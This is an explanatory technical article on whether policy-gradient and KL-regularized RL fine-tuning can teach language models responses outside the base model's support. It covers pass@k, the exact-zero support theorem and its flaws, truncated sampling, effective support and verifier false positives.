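# Support preservation in policy-gradient and KL-regularized fine-tuning of language models

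## How a language model is fine-tuned with rewards, and what its support is

Reinforcement learning is a way to improve a language model after pretraining, the much larger stage in which the model learns to predict text. The model produces responses to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Every response that training reinforces comes from the model itself, so nobody has to supply worked answers for it to copy. Much recent theoretical and empirical work is about whether training that reinforces only what the model samples can teach it a response that it never samples.

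The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. Several arguments conclude that fine-tuning a language model with rewards cannot add outcomes to its support. This conclusion is called support preservation, and researchers still disagree about it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as whether reinforcement learning can train new behaviours into a model or only raises the probability of correct behaviours it already has.

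Whether reinforcement learning can produce responses that the original model never samples affects how best to spend a training budget. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that if a model already produces full solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them dependable, but if it almost never does, it may first need another kind of training, such as supervised examples. Best-of-N sampling, an alternative that requires no training, draws N responses from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. If reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the original model already samples, it doesn't give the model a new ability, and its advantages over best-of-N are that it saves computation, possibly a great deal, and doesn't need a scorer at the time of use.

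### Tokens, logits and the probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

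With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax formula gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising a single logit lowers the probability of every other token. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so no probability is ever exactly zero when the logits are finite. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

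The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Any particular long response is therefore improbable, even if the model often produces close variants of it. When a prompt has many acceptable responses, their total probability is more useful. The correct mass, c, is the sum of the probabilities that the base model gives to all correct responses to a prompt, which is also the chance that one sampled response is correct.

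In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the current state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. We write q for the base model, the model before reinforcement learning starts, and π for the trained policy, the model during or after reinforcement learning.

### Rollouts and verifiers

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the current policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called the verifier checks each rollout and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the verifier extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches 77 through faulty reasoning also gets a 1. For a prompt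 asking for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the code on a few inputs with known outputs.

The running example is a single hard prompt on which the base model has a correct mass of c = 0.0001. Each training step samples a group of G = 16 rollouts for this prompt. The expected number of samples needed to see a correct response is 1/c (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*), which is 10,000 here. The chance that a group contains at least one correct rollout is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.0016 (roughly one group in 625).

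The group size in the running example is realistic. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the report on one of the first openly released reasoning models, describes sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every training step. The rule-based reward added a score for correct formatting to the score for a correct answer. The running example scores only whether the answer is correct.

### From rewards to a gradient

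The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, J, which for one prompt is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) times the reward r(x, y). Nobody can enumerate all possible responses. An identity from calculus gets around this: the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Substituting it into the sum puts the factor π(y | x) back in front of every term, and a sum weighted by π is just an average over responses drawn from π. The result is the REINFORCE gradient, which dates from 1992:

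∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y sampled from π

Moving the weights along the gradient of log π(y | x) makes response y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the gradient has one term per token. In practice, the optimizer replaces the exact average with an average over sampled rollouts. Huang and colleagues point out that with rewards of 0 and 1, this estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. In the running example, plain REINFORCE with 16 rollouts would leave the model unchanged in more than 99.8% of steps.

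Gradient estimates from so few samples are noisy, so it is standard to subtract a baseline b from the reward r. The difference, r − b, is the rollout's advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response it applies to. The extra term is b times the sum of the gradients of all response probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The baseline does change individual updates. A failed rollout has a reward of 0 and would contribute nothing without a baseline, but a baseline between 0 and 1 gives it a negative advantage, so the update lowers its probability.

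Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual choice, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, does without that network and compares the rollouts of a group with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

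Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes the verifier. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about 3.87 and each of the 15 failures has about −0.26. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. If all 16 rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same happens when all 16 succeed, since advantages depend only on reward differences within a group. In the running example, all-fail groups are by far the most common.

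GRPO has two further parts. It limits how far one batch can move the policy by clipping the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. It can also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the base model at first. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over sampled responses of the log ratio between the two models' probabilities:

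KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y sampled from π

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger KL coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Some authors write the coefficient as 1/β or 1/η, so a larger β or η lets the policy move further from the reference. According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model's language fluent and discourage it from exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 for R1, and Lambert reports that many later recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty.

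### pass@k

Much of the evidence on support comes from one measure. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a single prompt with correct mass c and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its prompts. pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. On the running example, pass@16 is 0.16%, pass@1,000 is 9.5% and pass@10,000 is 63%, all from the same unchanged model. A low pass@1 is thus compatible with a respectable pass@k if k is large enough.

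Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure over from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and worked out how to estimate it. Drawing just k samples per problem and noting whether any passes gives a very noisy figure. Estimating c first and putting the estimate into the formula above gives one that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the number m that pass, and compute the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain at least one success:

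pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. One of the programming problems they print had a probability of 0.005 that a single sample from their model, Codex, would pass its tests. At k = 100 that becomes 39%.

Pass@k depends on sampling settings such as the temperature, a number that divides all the logits. A temperature above one flattens the distribution and makes unusual responses more frequent, while a temperature below one does the opposite. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k, so Qu treats it as one measure of support and not as support itself. For example, if every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, uniform guessing reaches a pass@1,000 of 63%, while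 the running example needs 10,000 samples to reach the same score.

### Exact support, and three claims that share a name

The exact support of a model on a prompt is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero:

supp(q) = { y : q(y | x) > 0 }

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the usual reference for support preservation, includes only correct responses in the support. Effective support, the practical counterpart, is the set of responses, or of questions solved, that are probable enough to appear within a stated number of samples. People who write that reinforcement learning "preserves support" may mean any of three claims.

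The exact-zero claim is that a response with probability zero under the base model still has probability zero after training. Wu and colleagues state it as a theorem about training on the model's own samples.

The small-probability claim is about responses whose probability is positive but too low for training to sample them in practice. Wu and colleagues set a cutoff, such as 0.0001, and argue that a correct response whose probability is below the cutoff will tend to stay below it.

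The solved-questions claim is that a trained model, given many attempts at each question, solves only questions that the base model could also solve with the same number of attempts. Which response solves a question doesn't matter. The natural test is pass@k at large k.

Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another. No sampling experiment can confirm the exact-zero claim, because, as Qu observes, a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. The other two claims can also differ for the same prompt, since one is about the probability of single responses and the other is about their total probability. For example, a base model might answer a prompt correctly half the time, with that probability spread evenly over a million differently worded solutions. Each solution then has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1/200 of the cutoff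 of 0.0001. The model therefore has no correct response in its effective support if we count single responses, but it easily solves the question if we count questions.

In the running example, the correct mass is above zero, so the base model's exact support contains at least one correct response, and the exact-zero claim does not rule out learning it. Whether the question is within effective support depends on how many samples are drawn. Someone who draws 16 will almost certainly conclude that the model cannot solve it, but someone who draws 50,000 will almost certainly find a solution.

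## The claim for responses of exactly zero probability

In July 2025, in the first version of *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues stated the exact-zero claim as a theorem. It concerns on-policy training, in which the rollouts come from the policy that the optimizer is updating. If such training starts at the base model q and arrives at a policy π, then for every prompt x

supp(π(· | x)) ⊆ supp(q(· | x))

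Since the support here contains only correct responses, the theorem means that the trained policy can produce no correct response that the base model could not already produce. A corollary extends this to pass@k. As k grows without limit,

lim pass@k(π) ≤ lim pass@k(q)

Wu and colleagues interpret the corollary to mean that the trained model cannot outperform the base model in the limit as the number of samples grows.

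### The proof, step by step

The proof is an induction over training steps. Training starts at q, so at the outset π and q have the same support. Now suppose that at some later step a correct response y\* has probability zero. With θ for the model's weights and η for the learning rate, the next update is

θ′ = θ + η ∇ E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / q(y | x) ) ], with y sampled from π

The average runs over responses sampled from π, so training never samples y\*, and y\* contributes nothing to the gradient. Wu and colleagues conclude that y\* still has probability zero after the update, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

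The starting point is true by construction. The problem is the supposition that some response has probability zero. Finite logits, as noted earlier, never produce a token probability of exactly zero, so the product of such probabilities isn't zero either. For example, a token whose logit is 50 below the highest one has a nonzero probability of at most 2 × 10⁻²². Unless something outside the softmax forbids a token, every response that fits within the length limit is in the exact support of every such model. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in the same version, shortly after the theorem, that its conditions rarely hold in practice for this reason.

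The theorem is therefore true for an ordinary language model but rules nothing out, because both supports contain every correct response of permitted length. The support of an untrained network with random weights also contains all of these responses, so exact support is useless as a measure of what a model can do.

The next step, that a response with zero probability contributes no gradient, is sound. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a probability of zero is a minimum, and the slope of a smooth function is zero at a minimum.

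A response with zero probability can still gain probability through updates based on other responses. For example, a policy might have a single adjustable number θ and three possible responses, of which U is wrong and V and W are correct. V has probability θ, W has probability (θ − 0.1)², and U has the rest. At θ = 0.1, the probabilities of U, V and W are 0.9, 0.1 and exactly 0. Training samples V, rewards it and raises θ to 0.2. W now has probability 0.01, although no rollout contained it and its own gradient was zero. Language models aren't built this way, but they too use the same weights to determine the probabilities of all responses, so an update based on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

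The last step would be valid if each update multiplied a response's old probability by a finite factor, because zero times any finite factor is zero. Wu and colleagues use an idealized update of this kind elsewhere in the paper, but a real optimizer changes the weights, which in turn changes the probabilities.

### What is left of the pass@k corollary

The corollary follows from the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ, where c is a policy's correct mass. As k grows, pass@k tends to 1 if c is positive and stays at zero if c is zero. The trained policy could therefore have a higher limit than the base model only if its correct mass were positive and the base model's were zero, which is impossible by the theorem.

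With an unmasked softmax, both policies have positive correct mass on any prompt that has a correct response of permitted length. Both limits are therefore 1, and the corollary reduces to 1 ≤ 1, which holds whether training raises or lowers the correct mass. In the running example, the base model needs about 46,000 samples to reach a pass@k of 99%. The trained policy would need seven if training raised the correct mass to 0.5, and 4.6 million if training lowered it to one in a million.

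Wu and colleagues present the corollary next to the observation that base models often overtake trained models when both get many attempts. This happens at a finite number of attempts k, so a statement about the limit cannot explain it. In the proof of another theorem in the same version, they also make the inequality strict under what they call typical conditions. The strict inequality could hold only if training reduced the total probability of correct responses to exactly zero, which is impossible with finite logits.

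Wu and colleagues later moved the theorem and its proof to an appendix, in a revision that also added a question mark to the title and presented the work as an empirical investigation. They dropped the theorem from the October 2026 version, where they write that training leaves nominal support unchanged, because it already includes every permitted response, but that reweighting can still bring some responses within practical reach. The paper's counts of solutions gained and lost come from sampling and never depended on the theorem.

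### Where exact zeros come from

An exact zero requires a logit of minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. Masking produces such zeros by replacing the logits of forbidden tokens with minus infinity before the softmax. As long as the mask forbids a token in a given context, every response that uses the token there has probability zero whatever the weights are, and the theorem holds.

The claim also holds for supervised training on worked examples. Such training cannot raise a masked token's probability either, because the limit comes from the mask rather than from training on the model's own samples.

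Developers use fixed masks mostly to enforce a format. A grammar mask, for instance, forbids at each position every token that would break the syntax of a programming language or data format. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a dialogue model that picks a named strategy and then writes an utterance that follows it. A trie, a tree that spells out the permitted strategy names token by token, restricts the choice of strategy, while the utterance can use the whole vocabulary. The training code computes both the old and the new policy's strategy probabilities on the restricted set, so a strategy missing from the trie keeps probability zero throughout training, even if it would have earned a high reward.

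Truncated sampling is a more common source of zeros. It removes improbable tokens at each position and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the usual rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, and min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

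The three tokens from the earlier softmax example, here called A, B and C, have logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Top-k with k = 2 removes C and rescales A and B to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 does the same here, because A and B have a combined probability of 0.91. Both sampling methods give C a probability of zero, although the model gives it 0.09.

These zeros need not last, because the sampler recomputes the permitted set from the current policy. Suppose k = 2 and two rollouts in succession choose B and fail. If each has an advantage of −1, the step size is 1 and the logits can move independently, B's logit falls from 1 to about 0.25 and then to −0.68, while C's rises from 0 to 0.16. C is now in the top two, so the sampler can draw it. With top-p at 0.9, the same two updates instead leave A as the only permitted token, because they raise its probability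 to about 0.95.

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) introduced an earlier algorithm, NLPO, that makes this refreshing of the mask part of training. NLPO sets the probability of tokens outside a top-p set to zero, using a copy of the policy that it updates only at intervals. A token excluded under one copy can therefore be available under the next.

Truncated samplers therefore meet the theorem's premise, since they assign some responses exactly zero probability, but its conclusion can be false for them. With the same truncation settings, a correct response may have zero probability under the base model and nonzero probability under the trained policy.

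Rounding can also produce zeros, because a positive number too small for the computer's number format underflows, meaning that it rounds to zero. In the 32-bit floating-point format, this happens to the exponential of a logit about 104 below the highest one. In the 16-bit half-precision format, a gap of about 17 is enough. Training code usually works with logarithms of probabilities, which stay finite in such cases. The logarithm of e⁻¹⁰⁴, for example, is −104. A sampler that uses the rounded probabilities cannot draw a token whose probability has rounded to zero, but the token's logit is still finite, so a later update can raise it.

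### Truncated rollouts and the training update

Several recent training systems truncate the sampling distribution during rollouts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a successor to R1, explains that without truncation the sampler sometimes draws extremely improbable tokens, which then become targets for the optimizer. But if the learner, which computes the update, uses the full softmax, it gives nonzero probability to tokens the sampler excluded. DeepSeek-AI therefore stores the set of permitted tokens at every position of every rollout and applies the same mask to the policy during the update. DeepSeek-AI calls this method Keep Sampling Mask and reports that combining it with top-p sampling keeps the model's language consistent during training.

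*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the same technique as a formula that sets the learner's logits to minus infinity outside the sampled top-p set, as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does. Its experiments use the simpler remedy of turning truncation off, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) surveys training frameworks, inference engines and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclose how sampling was done during training, seven leave a mismatch uncorrected. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026.

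The standard correction for sampling from the wrong distribution is an importance weight, the learner's probability for a sample divided by the sampler's. It works for small discrepancies between distributions that both give the sample a positive probability. Such discrepancies arise even without truncation, because training systems usually generate rollouts with one engine and compute gradients with another. *P1-VL* (2026) traces these differences to numerical precision, optimization strategies and the low-level code that runs the calculations. *QaRL* (2026) describes two refinements, one that caps large weights and one that discards the samples that have them.

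Importance weights cannot undo truncation. In the example with tokens A, B and C, A and B each have a weight of 0.91, but C never appears in a rollout, so no weight can be applied to it.

The missing token also undermines the argument that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, which relies on averaging over the policy's full distribution. Wang and colleagues work out what happens instead. If every token drawn from a truncated sampler μ gets the same advantage a, the logits change on average by

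Δz = η a (μ − π)

For A, B and C, the difference μ − π is about +0.066, +0.024 and −0.090. A positive a lowers C's logit and a negative a raises it, even though no rollout contains C. This happens even if every logit is a separate parameter. Training with truncated rollouts and an uncorrected learner therefore systematically changes the probabilities of tokens that the sampler never draws.

The effect can persist in GRPO even though the advantages in a group sum to zero over responses. Many implementations average the loss over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. Long responses also fail more often, so the average advantage per token can be negative, and probability then moves towards the excluded tokens.

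Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a model with two billion parameters, sampling with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. They counted over-length responses as failures. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% by step 25 and to zero by step 50, as the policy spread its probability more widely over tokens. When the learner rescaled its probabilities over the sampled tokens, which is equivalent to replaying the mask, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps. Importance weights left 98% of the drift, since they multiply it by the share of probability that truncation keeps, about 0.99 in these runs, and don't change its direction.

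A nine-billion-parameter model started at 78.7% accuracy, and ten uncorrected steps lowered it to 75.3%. Rescaling the learner instead raised accuracy to 84.2%, and sampling without truncation raised it to 84.0%. All these runs began from a checkpoint already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch, so some of the gain may be recovery from earlier damage.

Replaying the mask makes the update consistent, but rollouts still cannot sample the excluded tokens. Suppose that in the running example every correct response begins with the same rare token. Without truncation, about one rollout in 10,000 is correct. If top-p sampling excludes that token, no rollout will be correct until updates from other responses or other prompts bring the token into the permitted set.

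Truncation affects measurements of support in the same way. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues evaluated models by sampling with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14 at some position, the temperature changes these to about 0.954 and 0.046. Top-p then removes the less likely token, which the model would otherwise choose about one time in seven, so it never appears there even in thousands of samples.

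## Effective support: what a finite number of samples can reach

Since exact support includes almost everything, a useful definition needs a cutoff above zero. Wu and colleagues have proposed two such definitions, one that applies the cutoff to single responses and one that applies it to whole questions.

The first version of *The Invisible Leash* uses single responses. With C for the set of correct responses to a prompt, the ε-support of the base model is

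supp_ε(q) = { y ∈ C : q(y | x) > ε }

where ε is the cutoff, for example 0.0001.

This definition is unusable for long responses. The same version reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model has a perplexity of 1.36 on some of its own solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. This means the (geometric) average probability of a token is about 0.74. At that rate, any response longer than about 30 tokens has a probability below 0.0001, and a response of 10,000 tokens, roughly this model's average on mathematics benchmarks, has a probability of about 10⁻¹³³⁵. By this definition, the model has no support on any problem that takes long reasoning, even one it almost always gets right.

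The experiments never used the definition literally. The categories in the AIME 2024 results add up to 30, which is the number of problems, so Wu and colleagues were already counting questions. In the October 2026 version, the definition matches the counting. Let s be the probability that one sampled response to question x passes the verifier. The accessible questions for a model p are then

A_ε(p) = { x : s_p(x) > ε }

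Like the correct mass c, the success probability s covers all the ways to write a correct solution. But s also depends on the temperature, truncation and length limit, and it includes any incorrect solutions the verifier accepts. In the running example, s = c = 0.0001 if the sampler uses the model's full distribution and the verifier makes no mistakes.

### What a run of failures can rule out

By the pass@k formula, the chance that n independent samples contain at least one success is

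1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Wu and colleagues count a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of its n responses passes.

If none passes, s may still be positive, but it is unlikely to be large. The usual upper bound is the value u at which n failures in a row would have only a small probability α. Solving (1 − u)ⁿ = α gives

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and u is close to 3/n. After 8,192 failures, u is about 0.00037. In the running example, s = 0.0001 is well below this bound, so 8,192 failures are too few to rule it out, and about 30,000 would be needed.

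The bound applies to one question at a time. Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, has 272 questions in these experiments. For all 272 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, α must shrink to 0.05/272 for each question, which raises the bound after 8,192 failures to about 0.001.

### Training draws far fewer samples than evaluation

An evaluation can draw thousands of samples per question, but training draws one group of rollouts each time a prompt is used. Using a prompt ten times with 16 rollouts each gives 160 samples, and if all of them fail, s could still be as high as 1.9%.

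Real runs may visit a prompt less often than that. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples, made 1.6 passes through its training questions in 10,400 steps. With 16 outputs per visit, that is about 26 samples per question.

| Samples | Chance of a success if s = 0.0001 | 95% upper bound on s after no success | s that gives an even chance of a success |
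|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one group) | 0.16% | 17% | 4.2% |
| 26 (R1-Zero, average) | 0.26% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 160 (ten visits) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.43% |
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 0.29% | 0.068% |
| 8,192 | 56% | 0.037% | 0.0085% |

If a question has s = 0.001, an evaluation with 8,192 samples will almost certainly include a correct response, so the question will count as supported. But 160 training rollouts have only a 15% chance of including one, so most training runs would never reward a correct response to that question. These figures assume that s stays the same between training visits to the question, but updates on other prompts can raise or lower it.

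*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines prompts in this gap. It sorts prompts by the base model's behaviour into solved-easy, reachable, boundary and out-of-reach. In the paper's idealized model, training can settle on a wrong answer before it samples one of the rare correct responses. Losses should then be concentrated among boundary prompts, because the base model already has little chance of solving out-of-reach prompts.

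Training can also miss a rare method on a question that the model often solves. Let s be the total success probability and ρ the probability of a correct response that uses the rare method. Plyusov and colleagues derive the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures, and so produces an update, but no example of the rare method:

(1 − ρ)ᴳ − (s − ρ)ᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ

With s = 0.5, ρ = 0.01 and G = 16, this is 85%, so most updates on such a question reinforce only the more common solutions.

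### Noise near the cutoff

Whether a question near the cutoff counts as supported in an evaluation is largely a matter of chance. A question with s = 0.0001 has a 56% probability of counting as supported when the evaluation uses 8,192 samples. Two such evaluations of the same model therefore give different results for that question with probability 2 × 0.56 × 0.44, or about 49%.

If a benchmark contained 40 such questions, comparing two runs of the same model would show about ten questions solved only in the first run and ten only in the second. These apparent gains and losses cancel on average, but the noise inflates both, so it also affects the retention and discovery counts that Wu and colleagues compute from such comparisons.

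Drawing more samples lowers the uncertain range but doesn't make it narrower in relative terms. At n = 8,192, the chance of at least one success is between 5% and 95% for any s from about 0.000006 to 0.00037, a nearly sixtyfold range. With ten times as many samples, both ends are ten times lower.

The scores Wu and colleagues published differ between versions of their paper. In July 2025, they reported that the base model solved 86.7% of the AIME 2024 problems (26 problems) with 8,192 samples each. In October 2026, they reported 93.3% (28 problems) with the same number of samples, temperature and top-p, and they don't explain the difference. The trained model, ProRL, also solved two more problems, and both models' scores on AIME 2025 rose, so a change in procedure is at least as plausible as chance.

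### Temperature, truncation and length

Changing the sampling temperature can move a question into or out of the effective support without changing the model's weights. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so s is either 0 or 1. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured s at higher temperatures for four open models on questions about code, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

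For almost all questions, as the temperature rose, s either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Orly and colleagues call a temperature efficient for a question if s is at least half its peak value there. Harder questions have narrower efficient ranges and share fewer efficient temperatures, though both trends are only logarithmic in the number of samples a question requires.

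An evaluation at one temperature can miss questions that the model solves at another. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one sample at temperature zero. Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at temperature 0.6, and 73.3% when a success at any temperature counted.

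Pooling also uses about twelve times as many samples. As a control, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe drew 13,312 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and found valid solutions to no more problems than with 1,024. On this benchmark of 30 problems, varying the temperature helped more than adding samples.

Their example of a problem that depends on temperature is less convincing. Two of 1,024 responses solved it at 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the success probability s had been 2/1,024 at both temperatures, the run at 0.9 would still have had a 14% chance of finding no solution. Orly and colleagues find that the best mixture of temperatures beats any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. The advantage is much smaller if the single temperature is tuned to the number of samples. A temperature chosen for good pass@1 may therefore be poor for measuring support.

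Sampling temperature can also affect comparisons between base and trained models. Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning, continued to outperform its base model when Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased only the number of samples. When they pooled the base model's results over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, each model failed to solve three AIME 2025 problems, and two of those problems were the same for both models.

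Top-p sampling can reduce s to exactly zero by excluding a token that every correct response needs. The upper bound after n failures therefore applies to the model together with its sampler, and the model alone may have a much higher success probability. Wu and colleagues evaluate with top-p and a temperature of 0.6, whereas R1-Zero's rollouts used a temperature of 1. Training can thus sometimes sample a response that a much larger evaluation would never produce.

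A length limit can have the same effect, because a response cut off before its final answer counts as a failure. If every solution to a problem takes 40,000 tokens, s is zero under a limit of 32,768 tokens and may be substantial under 65,536. DeepSeek-AI raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a significant jump in performance and response length to the change.

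Strict format rules can hide correct answers too. ProRL had trained on data from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On these puzzles, the base model often gave answers in a form the verifier rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and extended the answer extraction to accept such forms. Otherwise, formatting would have accounted for part of the measured difference between the models.

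### Lucky guesses and wrongly accepted answers

Rare verifier errors also matter more at large sample sizes. Suppose a model cannot solve a question, but the verifier wrongly accepts one response in 10,000. With 8,192 samples, the question has a 56% chance of entering the empirical support. If the verifier wrongly accepts one response in 1,000, the question almost always enters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that infrequent false acceptances can affect their results at large sample sizes.

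Guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a base model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values in the test set. The model's pass@k reached 100% at k = 8,192. Uniform guessing among the 30 values would reach 97% with 100 samples.

A response can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions for missing steps and for errors of logic, calculation or concept. For one model tested on three benchmarks, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with benchmark difficulty. It was also much higher when they counted any success among N samples than when a reward model picked one response. They did not test models that produce long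 chains of reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much lucky answers inflate the base model's apparent support. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a manual check of the hardest questions that the models answered. In one set, 24 of the 25 questions the base model answered had at least one correct chain of reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. In a smaller set, the base model had five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model had four of six. Lucky answers therefore gave the base model no clear advantage.

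*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion using CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter base model appeared to catch up with or overtake its trained version in ordinary pass@k. The study attributes part of the base model's score to correct answers with flawed reasoning, which CoT-Pass@K excludes.

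The filter relies on an eight-billion-parameter model to judge each response several times. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges and found that none detected flawed reasoning satisfactorily. A judge's mistakes can also accumulate as k grows. If 1% of responses are correct guesses and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those, one response in 2,000 passes without a valid solution, and with 8,192 samples the question counts as solved 98% of the time.

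### Alternatives to pass@k at large k

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions on which a model's success probability is at least τ. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

At k = 8,192, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.00037, which is also the upper bound after 8,192 failures. Pass@k at this size therefore measures almost entirely whether success is possible at all, and gives little information about how reliable the model is.

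Dragoi and colleagues tested models on five kinds of mathematics problems that differed from the training data. The base model had a success probability of at least 0.2 on 14.9% of questions, compared with 22.7% after training with GRPO. At a threshold of 0.8, the share rose from 1.1% to 12.0%. A threshold above the guessing rate, which is about 0.033 for uniform guessing among 30 answers, can exclude guessing. But a threshold this high also excludes valid solutions that appear once in a thousand samples, and the dispute about support largely concerns those solutions.

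Limiting k has the same drawback. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that larger values reward repeated guessing and make it harder to tell models apart. In the running example, 32 samples would include at least one success only 0.3% of the time.

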